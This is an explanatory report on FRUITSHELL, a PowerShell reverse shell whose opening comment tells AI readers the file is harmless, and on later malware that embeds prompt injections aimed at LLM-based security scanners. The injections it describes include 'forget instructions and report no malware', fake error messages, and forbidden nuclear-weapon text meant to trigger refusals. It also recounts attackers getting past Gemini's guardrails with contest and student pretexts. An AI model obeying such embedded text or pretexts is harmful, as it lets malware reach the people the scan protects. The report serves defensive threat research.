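# FRUITSHELL: a PowerShell reverse shell with text aimed at AI security tools

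## What FRUITSHELL is and what its comment is for

FRUITSHELL is a short, publicly available script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. It runs in PowerShell, the scripting language that comes with Windows. Most of the script is ordinary, but it opens with a comment in which the author tells any AI model that might read the file that it is harmless.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) describes FRUITSHELL in one row of a table of five kinds of malware in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, its report of 5 November 2025 on how attackers use AI. According to GTIG, the script connects to an attacker's server and runs whatever commands arrive. Its code also contains fixed prompts "meant to bypass detection or analysis by LLM-powered security systems". An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that reads and writes text, including program code. GTIG lists the script's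 status as "Observed in operations" but does not name a victim or attacker, give a date, or say whether the prompts have ever worked.

So the public record of FRUITSHELL's use in attacks is very thin. The script itself is another matter, because anyone can read it.

### A reverse shell in PowerShell

A shell is a program that runs typed commands and prints the results. A remote shell lets a person type commands on one computer and run them on another. In a reverse shell, the victim's computer opens the connection to the attacker's. Attackers use this method because firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

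The attacker first sets up a computer, called a command-and-control (C2) server, to wait for that call. A reverse shell can't get itself running on the victim's machine, so the attacker also needs a phishing email, a stolen password or some earlier foothold. Once running, the script connects to the C2 server's address, which the attacker has written into it beforehand. When the attacker types a command, the script has PowerShell execute it, sends back the output and waits for the next one. This repeats until one side closes the connection.

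The attacker can use that loop to do roughly what the account that started the script could do. *Turtles, Clams, and Cyber Threat Actors* (Brown and Boychenko, 2025) mentions running commands and browsing, uploading and downloading files. It names APT28, a group attributed to Russian military intelligence, among those well known for using shells to keep access to a system.

PowerShell suits a reverse shell because it comes with Windows, so the attacker has no extra program to install, and it can open network connections and run system commands. *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), published by agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, CISA, NZ NCSC and NCSC-UK), notes that attackers used PowerShell after gaining access in many publicly acknowledged intrusions, some by ransomware groups. It nevertheless advises organisations to keep PowerShell, because administrators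 use it to automate routine work, defenders use it to investigate incidents, and blocking it stops parts of Windows from running properly.

A defender therefore can't treat a script as suspicious just because it's written in PowerShell, so a person or program has to examine its contents. Since Windows 10, a feature called the Antimalware Scan Interface has passed scripts to compatible antivirus software, including content that exists only in memory. How well this works depends on how the software handles the text.

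### Signatures and AI analysis

Security tools have traditionally detected malware by matching signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, such as a distinctive string, a sequence of bytes or a fingerprint of the whole file. Matching is fast and takes little computing power, but renaming a script's variables and rearranging its commands can let it do the same thing without matching a signature. Modern antivirus products use other methods too, but people who disguise malicious scripts have long focused on this weakness.

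AI analysis means giving a suspicious file to an LLM and asking what it does or whether it is malicious. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks submitted files with many antivirus engines, introduced a feature of this kind, Code Insight, in April 2023, starting with PowerShell files. According to VirusTotal (2023), the model saw only the file's content, not antivirus results or other information about it. It produced a description in plain language. SC Media, a security news outlet, wrote in 2024 that such a description can show how a script might serve malicious or legitimate purposes, whereas traditional antivirus software only labels it "malicious" or "not malicious".

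Some AI engines also return a verdict. VirusTotal shows several of them side by side under the name Crowdsourced AI. According to VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Exodia Labs* (2025), one engine added in October 2025 analyzes Chrome extensions and labels each one benign, suspicious or malicious.

A one-day comparison gives some idea of what this kind of reading adds. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran Code Insight on all 9,981 programs for Apple devices that it first received that day. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reported that at least one of more than 70 antivirus engines flagged 67 of the files, while Code Insight classified 164 as malicious. Manual review showed that 30 of the antivirus alarms were mistakes by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then fixed. One of the files that every engine missed was a program that downloaded further malicious code and sent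 the victim's data to a C2 server. Ten days later, eleven engines flagged it.

The 164 is not a count of real malware, because many of the extra files were things like adware and game cheats, and Code Insight also made mistakes. In one case it accurately described a legitimate component of a programming tool but still labelled it malicious, because it had no way to determine the component's purpose. VirusTotal was also testing its own product and did not establish the true status of every file. Still, the test shows why someone who wants a malicious file to pass unnoticed would now care about the AI's verdict as well as the antivirus engines'.

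An LLM may also read such a file outside VirusTotal. In 2025 Check Point Research, a security company's research team, described many malware analysts connecting LLMs to IDA Pro, a standard tool for disassembling programs.

### Why a model can take file contents for an instruction

A model that judges a file by its contents alone gets all its information about the file from whoever wrote it. This is a more serious problem for LLMs because they have no built-in boundary between the material they examine and the instructions they follow.

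An AI-analysis tool typically sends the model one long piece of text that combines the developers' request for a description or verdict with the suspicious file. The model processes all of it as a single sequence of tokens, or small chunks of text, and predicts which token comes next. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by adding text to the file so that the model treats it as an instruction.

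David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the model may follow it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond submitting text for it to read. A malware author is in the same position when an AI tool analyzes their file.

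In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking comfort from comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In both, an attacker gets data executed as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the data separately, in a form the database will never execute, but LLMs have no equivalent protection. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training a model to prioritize their instructions or by marking untrusted text, but David C thinks it may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

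VirusTotal was already familiar with prompt injection. Its *VT Code Insight* (2023), a Q&A from that May, records numerous trial prompt injections within days of the feature's announcement. At that point, the company had found no malware used in real attacks that was designed to confuse Code Insight. It declined to filter out files containing prompt injections, saying that its job was to scan everything and that it could learn from the attempts.

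### The script and its comment

The most useful description of FRUITSHELL comes from Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls it a simple reverse shell and the first malware in a category that Talos named AI-analysis evasion: malware containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. ("First" here has to mean first among malware, given the trial files that VirusTotal saw in 2023.)

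The script sets up an ordinary network connection using variables named after fruit, including apple, banana and cherry. The names don't affect how the script runs. They are obfuscation, meant to make the code look unfamiliar to a person or to a program searching for known patterns.

In the two-line comment above the code, the author tells AI readers that they need not analyse the file and claims that the script is not malicious and only generates prime numbers. Fetterman found no code for generating prime numbers in the script.

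A comment is a note in code for whoever reads it, and PowerShell ignores it when running the script. Without these two lines, the script would open the same connection and run the same commands. The comment also doesn't hide the network traffic or disable antivirus software. It can matter only if a reader believes it, and a human analyst who finds a note telling AI systems to look away will presumably examine the script more closely.

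Because FRUITSHELL is a PowerShell script, its author can put text meant for an LLM in a comment. Scripts are usually distributed as written, so an AI-analysis tool that reads the script will read its comments too. Compiling a program normally removes the comments, so the text would have to go elsewhere in a compiled file.

The comment tells the reader not to analyse the file and makes a false claim about prime numbers, and these could mislead a model in different ways. The instruction is prompt injection. The false claim might mislead even a model that never follows instructions found in a file, because comments in honest code usually describe what the code does, and the model might treat this one as evidence. But the claim is easy to check, because the script is short and a model that compares the comment with the code beneath it will find a network connection and no prime numbers.

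### From a testing repository to "observed in operations"

Fetterman traces FRUITSHELL to a public repository on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. GTIG's row has no link or file fingerprint to confirm the match, but GTIG also calls the script publicly available, and *AI Malware*, an overview by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes it as a script for penetration testers. Organisations hire these testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

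The repository's author added the script in late January 2025, a little over nine months before GTIG's report. According to SourcePulse's *PSSW100AVB*, a summary page for the repository, the collection consists mainly of reverse shells designed to get past antivirus software, and the author expects antivirus companies to catch up with each one within two or three weeks. The new script also included text meant to defend it against AI security tools, which was new for the repository.

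The repository presents the script as a way to evade AI-based detection and, according to SourcePulse's summary, attributes this to the comment about prime numbers. This is the script author's own claim. To confirm it, someone would have to give a model the script with and without the comment, several times each, because an LLM can give different answers for the same file.

A testing tool can become malware "observed in operations" simply because an attacker uses it. A penetration tester and a criminal need the same thing from a reverse shell, and the code is identical in both cases. The difference is whether the computer's owner gave permission, which no one can tell from the file. Anybody can download a public script, replace the server address with their own and run it on a machine they have broken into. Attackers have done this with testing tools for years. GTIG mentions Metasploit and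 Cobalt Strike, two well-known frameworks sold or shared for security testing, as common tools in hostile activity.

This limits what we can infer from GTIG's status label. The label, which appears in a report about adversaries, means that GTIG saw the script in use. It doesn't show that whoever used the script cared about the comment, since someone who wanted a working reverse shell could have copied this one, comment included, without thinking about AI analysis. (Other people have since copied the comment into unrelated scripts, which looks more deliberate.) The label also doesn't show that any AI-analysis tool read the file during an attack, let alone that one let it through.

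### A target of the malware, not a part of it

FRUITSHELL works without calling an AI model. This is easy to miss because GTIG lists it in an overview of malware with "novel AI capabilities", alongside four programs that do use an LLM. FRUITSHELL's comment is instead meant to stop the defender's AI tools from doing their job.

Whether FRUITSHELL counts as "AI malware" depends on the definition. Recorded Future reserves the term for software that depends on generative AI for its core development or its behaviour when it runs. Nothing in the public descriptions of FRUITSHELL meets that test, but the company still lists it, at the second of five maturity levels, on the grounds that its author had LLMs in mind. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) sets out Talos's broader definition of AI-integrated malware, which clearly includes FRUITSHELL because it also covers malware that explicitly targets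 AI systems.

When malware sends requests to a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model can close the account behind them, and a defender can watch the network for the traffic. FRUITSHELL sends no such requests, so it has no account to close and produces no such traffic to detect. An AI company can therefore influence what happens only through the model that reads the file.

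## Google's November 2025 report and the other malware it listed

The other four programs in the table from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) do use an LLM while they run. GTIG based a large claim on them in its November report, writing that attackers no longer used AI only to work faster but were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", which it called a "new operational phase of AI abuse". A short announcement from Google (2025) on the same day made the milder claim that attackers were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". The report contains examples of both deployment and experimentation.

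### Four findings and the evidence for them

GTIG's first key finding was that some malware now calls an LLM during an attack, a technique it named "just-in-time" AI. The second was that attackers invented cover stories to get past Gemini's guardrails, the training and filters that make an LLM refuse dangerous requests. GTIG also found that the underground market for illicit AI tools had matured, and that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of an attack, from researching targets to stealing data.

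The evidence came from malware samples, activity on Gemini accounts, and posts on English- and Russian-language underground forums. The account activity is unusually direct evidence because Google runs Gemini and could see what the attackers asked for. But it doesn't cover what the same groups did with other models.

The forum posts are weaker evidence, since sellers advertise what they think buyers want. Sellers of almost every notable tool advertised help with phishing. The seller of one product, Xanthorox, presented it as a custom, self-hosted AI, but GTIG later found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

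The claim of a new phase depends mainly on the malware, because most of the Gemini activity doesn't support it. GTIG notes several times that what it saw resembled its January 2025 findings, when attackers used Gemini for productivity rather than new capabilities. One North Korean group, for example, researched where cryptocurrency wallets keep their data and had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings.

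### Malware that uses an LLM while it runs

GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a dropper (a program that installs other malware) written in VBScript, an older Windows scripting language. When it starts, it opens a decoy installer so the victim sees something ordinary. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's team found it by searching VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini.

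The script contains a key for Gemini's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. A module called "Thinking Robot" periodically uses the key to request new VBScript code for evading antivirus software, and saves the responses in a log. The script also has a function for updating itself with the new code, but in the samples GTIG describes, the author had disabled it by turning it into a comment. Another version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole script but keep the decoy, the key and the rewriting routine, so that each copy can produce the next.

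The report's table lists this regeneration as PROMPTFLUX's main capability, but the text below it describes incomplete features and a limit on calls to Gemini, and concludes that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Axios reports that the malware's author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see how well they escaped detection. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity and used what it had learned to make Gemini more likely to refuse such requests.

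The Russian group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, which GTIG describes as its first observation of malware querying an LLM in a live operation. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyber response team, reported the malware in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG.

The victim sees what looks like a program for generating images. In the background, PROMPTSTEAL uses Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, to request Windows commands from a Qwen coding model. The commands are for gathering information about the computer and copying documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever the model returns without checking it and sends the results to the attackers' server. GTIG thinks the attackers probably used stolen Hugging Face credentials.

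A competent programmer could have written those commands into the file, and the malware would then have worked without Hugging Face. APT28 presumably gained some concealment by using the model, because the commands are not in the file for a signature to match and the model may word them differently each time.

QUIETVAULT steals programmers' tokens for GitHub and for NPM, a registry of JavaScript packages. These tokens work like passwords for software, and the malware uploads them to a public GitHub repository that it creates. It also looks for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer, such as coding assistants that can read files, and prompts them to search for other secrets. Because the victim has already installed the AI tools, the attacker doesn't need an AI account, so an AI company may have no attacker's account to close.

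PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that uses an LLM to write scripts during the attack. The scripts search the victim's files, copy them out and encrypt them, on both Windows and Linux. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, researchers at the engineering school built it as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. GTIG labels it a proof of concept and includes it as one of the five entries in the table.

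The table below compares all five. The last column shows how many of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged a sample of each. These counts come from a 7 November 2025 report by The Cyber Express, a security news site, which used file fingerprints from Google.

| Malware | Type | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 | Engines that flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Reverse shell | Target: a comment addresses the defender's AI tools | Observed in operations | 20 of 62 (32%) |
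| PROMPTFLUX | Dropper | Tool: Gemini supplies new code | Experimental | 23 of 62 (37%) |
| QUIETVAULT | Credential stealer | Tool: the victim's own AI tools search for secrets | Observed in operations | 29 of 62 (47%) |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Data miner | Tool: a Qwen model writes commands | Observed in operations | 47 of 72 (65%) |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | Tool: an LLM writes scripts | Experimental | 50 of 72 (69%) |

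Attackers had used three of the five programs, but one of the three, FRUITSHELL, doesn't call an AI model. The other two, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, are enough to show that attackers have started deploying malware that uses AI, though two cases are not much of a basis for announcing a new phase. GTIG also wrote that the new phase involves tools that change their behaviour while running, but the program that best fits this description, PROMPTFLUX, was still in testing.

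### Students and contest players

Attackers who wanted help directly from Gemini simply lied about who they were. A group that GTIG links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini declined. When the group then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The group kept using this story when asking for help with phishing, exploiting particular software, and building web shells, which give an attacker control of a web server.

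An Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros (also known as MuddyWater), ran into refusals while developing malware. Its members claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. They also revealed the domain of their C2 server and an encryption key when they asked for help with a script that contained both, which helped Google disrupt their campaign.

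GTIG points out that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. The problem is hard to fix because a model that refused all such questions would be of little use to students and defenders. Other models have the same problem as Gemini. Cisco Talos studied material that attackers had left behind and found that guardrails "did not provide much protection" and that most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques.

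FRUITSHELL's comment is a similar pretext, but it is easier to catch because a model that reads the malware can compare the comment with the code. Gemini could not check whether someone was really in a contest.

### How much of a threat it was

Several security specialists thought the report had caused too much alarm. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for stopping the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, criticised PROMPTFLUX in a LinkedIn post that has since been partly redacted. *AI Autopsy* (O’Flaherty, 2025) reports his argument through Tony Gee, a security consultant who agrees with it. According to Gee, PROMPTFLUX contains no method for evading antivirus software and only prompts Gemini for one, which Gemini can't provide, so the malware doesn't work.

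This is a good objection to treating Gemini as an expert on evasion. Nothing in GTIG's description suggests that the model received information about which versions antivirus software had caught, so it could not use that information to improve them. But the objection goes a little too far, since a rewritten script can escape a signature even if the model has no information about it. A more practical difficulty is that every rewrite has to work, and a single faulty one could leave the malware broken on that computer.

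Hutchins and GTIG largely agree about what PROMPTFLUX could do in 2025, since GTIG itself said the malware could not compromise a victim. They disagree about how much we can learn from an unfinished program. GTIG called the technique an early and significant sign of what attackers would do next. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told O'Flaherty that most of this malware was experimental but that it was "a step forward from hypothetical".

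David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, argued in the same article that malware that depends on someone else's API has an extra way to fail. Google had already disabled the keys, so new infections would not work, and a request to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody uses it. His point applies well to PROMPTFLUX and partly to PROMPTSTEAL.

The VirusTotal figures are harder to interpret, partly because they cover only one sample of each family, two days after Google had drawn attention to the malware. About a third or more of the engines flagged each sample, which The Cyber Express took as a sign that the malware was easy to detect, but two thirds missed FRUITSHELL. FRUITSHELL's low detection rate is not evidence that its comment works, because the count covers antivirus engines and not the AI analysis that the comment addresses. The type of file may matter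 more, since the three scripts all scored below 50%, while PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK, which come as ordinary programs, scored 65% and 69%. Security companies had also known about those two for longer.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a larger study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how often such malware reaches real computers. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in telemetry, the records that security products send back from the computers they protect. Only 12 of the samples (3%) had appeared on computers protected by the company's Cortex XDR product, which had raised an alert for each one. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, samples that organisations had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

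The search covered customers' real systems, not test accounts, from December 2024 to June 2025. It ended in the month when GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, more than a year before Unit 42 published the results. None of the 12 belongs to the five families in GTIG's table. Most are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that was probably written partly with an LLM. The most widespread was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations.

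Unit 42 also searched by file fingerprint, which finds only exact copies. This is a serious limitation for a script like FRUITSHELL, because each attacker's own server address gives the file a different fingerprint. The search would also miss malware that had rewritten itself. The study is good evidence that most of the AI-related samples in public collections had not reached this company's customers by mid-2025, but it can't be used to estimate how common FRUITSHELL is.

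Unit 42 concludes more broadly that AI changes "how the code is authored, not how it executes". That fits FunkSec but not PROMPTSTEAL, which gets its commands from a model while it is running.

### What followed in 2026

GTIG sounded more cautious in its update of 12 February 2026, three months after announcing a new phase. It had not yet seen state-backed groups or influence campaigns achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The update also described a new program, HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for code that downloads and runs further malware. HONESTCUE then compiles that code in memory, so this stage leaves no file on the disk for antivirus software to scan. The prompts look harmless out of context, which makes them harder for guardrails to catch. GTIG thought HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group.

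By 11 May 2026, GTIG was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". For the first time, it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed they had developed with AI. It based this on the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. GTIG did not think the model was Gemini. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and GTIG believes that discovering it may have prevented this.

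The May update also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that ESET had found earlier. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes for the malware to carry out. GTIG still described PROMPTFLUX as experimentation.

Two other programs in the update, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, are closer to FRUITSHELL in purpose because they are also made to look harmless. Attackers with suspected links to Russia used them against Ukrainian organisations, after having an LLM fill them with harmless code to hide the malicious parts. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 separate places. This filler makes the disguise more believable than FRUITSHELL's, which is only a written claim that the script is harmless.

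In September 2026, Cisco Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses AI for more of the attack. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls it the first publicly documented Windows malware in which LLMs take over the role of the C2 server. It queries up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, and asks each to choose the next action from a short list that includes stealing credentials and keeping the malware running after a restart. The most popular choice wins, and DeepSeek's answer breaks ties.

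Using several providers partly addresses Sancho's objection, because the malware can carry on if one model refuses or one company closes an account. If they all do, it can't carry on, and it waits and tries again, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). The sample that Talos analysed had no code for another action on the malware's list, moving to other computers.

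Talos had no confirmation that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. The public version contains placeholders where the API keys should be, so Fetterman worked out the voting system from the code without seeing it run from start to finish. But traces in the file linked the developer to posts on criminal forums about payment card fraud, so the malware is less likely to be an academic demonstration like PROMPTLOCK.

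On 29 October, Cisco Talos reported observing NIK C2, another AI-integrated C2 framework, in the wild. GTIG's next update followed on 16 November. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the update describes an attack framework that exploited known, already patched flaws without human input.

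## Later malware that addresses AI tools, and tests of whether it works

In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Fetterman found its comment, word for word, in nine more scripts by at least four actors. None is a version of FRUITSHELL, and they vary in complexity. The comment also appears in ROZESHELL, which Fetterman describes as an advanced collection of scripts.

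The copiers even kept the claim about prime numbers, regardless of what their own scripts did. They presumably expected an AI tool to read their files. But adding two copied lines takes almost no effort, so the copying is not evidence that anyone had checked whether the comment works.

Cisco Talos also collected 84 samples of malware that uses the general technique, AI-analysis evasion, from January 2025 to July 2026. It sorted them into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Some of this malware is much more capable than a short reverse shell. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) reports that MANTLEMAZE also exploits flawed drivers to disable security software from inside the operating system's core, and that the embedded prompts now include "template spraying", text designed to trick particular LLMs.

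The 84 samples are files, not victims, and one busy developer can account for many of them. Talos finds them with CAIRN, a research toolkit that searches information about files, such as text extracted from them, without downloading or running them. Fetterman explains that one of its filters looks for text addressed to AI systems. This lets Talos search a very large collection quickly, but the filter will miss text that the malware's author has encrypted or worded unexpectedly. The four families don't include, at least by name, several of the cases below, so 84 is probably not a total.

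### Telling the model that the file is safe

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as something like an experiment. The program checks for signs that an analyst is running it in a virtual machine, tries to read a private login key, and sets up a connection through the Tor anonymity network. It prints the data it collects but doesn't send it anywhere.

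Because Skynet is a compiled program, its author stored the prompt as text that the program loads into memory, rather than in a comment. The variable holding the text has a name that insults AI. The prompt tells the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it has found no malware. Check Point identified neither the author nor a victim. Hendrik de Bruin, who heads a consulting unit at the company, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the program was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

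FRUITSHELL's author had published the same basic idea as Skynet more than four months earlier, although Check Point treated Skynet as the first attempt of its kind. Check Point noted that when defenders began running suspicious files in sandboxes (isolated test environments), malware authors found hundreds of ways to evade them. It correctly expected the same to happen with AI analysis.

A longer version of the same claim appeared in March 2026 on Workers, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare's service for running customers' code. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, describing the code as legitimate. Cloudflare found the script during a surge in programs that used Workers to relay other internet traffic. The script targeted Cloudflare's own automated review rather than a victim's computer.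 Cloudflare did not say who wrote it.

### Making the analysis look broken

Gaslight, a backdoor for Macs, contains false error messages instead of a claim that the file is safe. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. According to *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, Gaslight gives its operator a remote shell. It also carries a script for stealing browser data, command histories and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords.

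The program contains 38 invented system messages reporting problems such as an expired access token, a full disk, a lack of memory and a series of failed operations. The author surrounded them with markers like those an AI-analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file. A model that treated the messages as real might stop early or refuse to continue.

This is a cleverer idea than FRUITSHELL's. An AI agent that analyzes a file in many steps receives real error messages from its own tools, so a false one is less conspicuous than a note from an unknown source saying that the file is harmless. The model also can't disprove the message by reading the malware's code, because the message is about the analysis, not the malware.

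SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. It bases this on a related sample and on Apple's built-in malware scanner, which detects Gaslight under a family name that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. SentinelLABS doesn't name a victim or report testing the messages on a model. VirusTotal's antivirus engines still did not detect the file in late June, but, as with FRUITSHELL, this is not evidence that the embedded prompt works.

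### Provoking a refusal

Malware can also include text meant to make an AI model refuse to analyze the file. ESET found an example in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program used only by this group to deliver further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker because its apparent aim is to trigger the model's guardrails before the model reaches the malicious code.

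ESET did not identify the target further. It notes that UAC-0099 also checked for IDA Pro and other analysis tools in other recent attacks, so the comment fits the group's usual concern with analysts. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (7 September 2026) points out that nobody had publicly named a model or product that GuardBreaker had got past.

Criminals had used the same trick earlier in the summer in packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. The campaign goes by several names, including Hades, Miasma and Shai-Hulud. According to a description quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the malicious file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text that AI companies' policies forbid. The forbidden text is about nuclear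 and biological weapons.

The campaign targeted software developers. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* notes that it mostly affects packages for scientific work and machine learning. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reports that by 21 June 2026 researchers had found 23 malicious package versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, in addition to an earlier 37. None of these accounts names the people responsible.

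Besides trying to trigger refusals, the attackers included a prompt telling the model to ignore the malicious code and call the package clean. ESET attributes this finding to StepSecurity, another company studying the campaign. SentinelLABS mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code with a special string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it.

Another package on the JavaScript registry NPM repeated a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. ESET interprets this as an attempt to fill the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The security company Socket describes an NPM package that combines this flooding with prompt injection and comments meant to trigger safety rules.

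### What the tests measured

These samples show what their developers intended, but not whether any AI tool followed the embedded prompts. A laboratory test can show that, but only for the model, instructions and file tested. To establish that an embedded prompt defeated a victim's defences, an investigator would need records of the AI tool's response and what the security system did with it. The reports on Skynet, Gaslight and GuardBreaker contain no such records.

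Check Point describes one test of Skynet's prompt on each of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued with the analysis instead of giving the reply the malware's author wanted. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, the researchers used an analysis system built on MCP, a standard way of connecting models to other software, and it still recognised the file as malicious. Check Point thought the prompt was badly written and "probably not close to working".

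The text meant to cause refusals worked better. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a test in which the software security company JFrog gave one malicious Shai-Hulud file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's guardrails blocked the analysis every time, in the chatbot, the API and Claude Code. Gemini blocked it through the API, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and pointed out both the malicious code and the planted text.

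Cohen noticed that in the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text as well, before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The planted text had not fooled the model, so a more capable model would not necessarily have helped. A refusal lets the malware through only if the software around the model treats the lack of an answer as a clean result, or if nobody follows it up. Schneier on Security similarly attributes such failures to "weak pipelines".

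However, Cohen doesn't report giving the models in JFrog's test the same file without the planted text, so we can't be certain that the text caused every refusal. The malware itself may have contributed to some of them, because guardrails sometimes block security work that contains no such trick. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* (2026) describes a cloud model that refused to analyse Hugging Face's forensic data during a breach in July 2026.

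Cloudflare made this comparison by testing seven models on 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, first unchanged and then with different numbers of comments claiming that the code was safe. It made 18,400 requests in all. That total fits eight models better than seven, because 100 scripts in 23 versions each would take 18,400 requests with eight models and 16,100 with seven. Cloudflare did not name the models.

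Twenty comments affected the models very differently. One cheaper, faster model had the largest drop in detection rate, from 90% to 67%. Another model in that group improved from 65% to 75%, apparently because it treated the comments as suspicious. None of the three most advanced models did worse. The average detection rate across all seven models went from 68% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, the average rose to about 75%, but some of the advanced models gave garbled answers or refused, which could also disrupt an automated system.

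Cloudflare found that the models detected only 53% of the malicious scripts when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, compared with 67% when there were no comments. When the comments made up more than a quarter of a file, they detected close to 99%. Cloudflare infers that a small amount of false reassurance works best for evading detection.

But comments make up a tiny share of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models were already bad at judging large files. Cloudflare's own figures show this when they separate the scripts by size:

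| File size | Scripts | Detected with no added comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Among files over 3 MB, the comments lowered detection by about five percentage points. File size made a far bigger difference and probably explains most of the drop to 53%. Cloudflare concludes that burying malicious code in a lot of harmless code, much as the attackers behind LONGSTREAM did, works better than lying about the malicious code.

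Cloudflare's test is closer to FRUITSHELL than JFrog's is because it used false claims of safety, but it doesn't measure the effect of FRUITSHELL's comment. Cloudflare scattered its comments through the scripts at random, whereas FRUITSHELL has one comment at the top, which includes an instruction not to analyse the file. In an earlier round with short excerpts, Cloudflare put the claims in a single block, and most of the cheaper models became more likely to treat the code as suspicious.

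In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) found that AI agents that take compiled programs apart to work out what they do are vulnerable to prompt injections placed in the source code. They also showed that defenders can detect the injected text in the output of a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs readable code from a compiled program, and examined ways of disguising that text.

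### Talos's 35% and Check Point's two failures

The most quoted result comes from Talos. Fetterman, who did the research, reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux's newsletter applies the same figure to the techniques in general, but by Fetterman's account the weaker ones presumably succeeded less often.

Talos's summary gives the percentage without the models, the number of runs or the definition of success. A steered outcome might mean that the model called the malware safe, but it might also include a refusal or a milder warning. Cloudflare's models missed about a third of the malicious scripts even without an added comment, so some of Talos's 35% could be ordinary error if it counted every wrong verdict as a success for the attacker.

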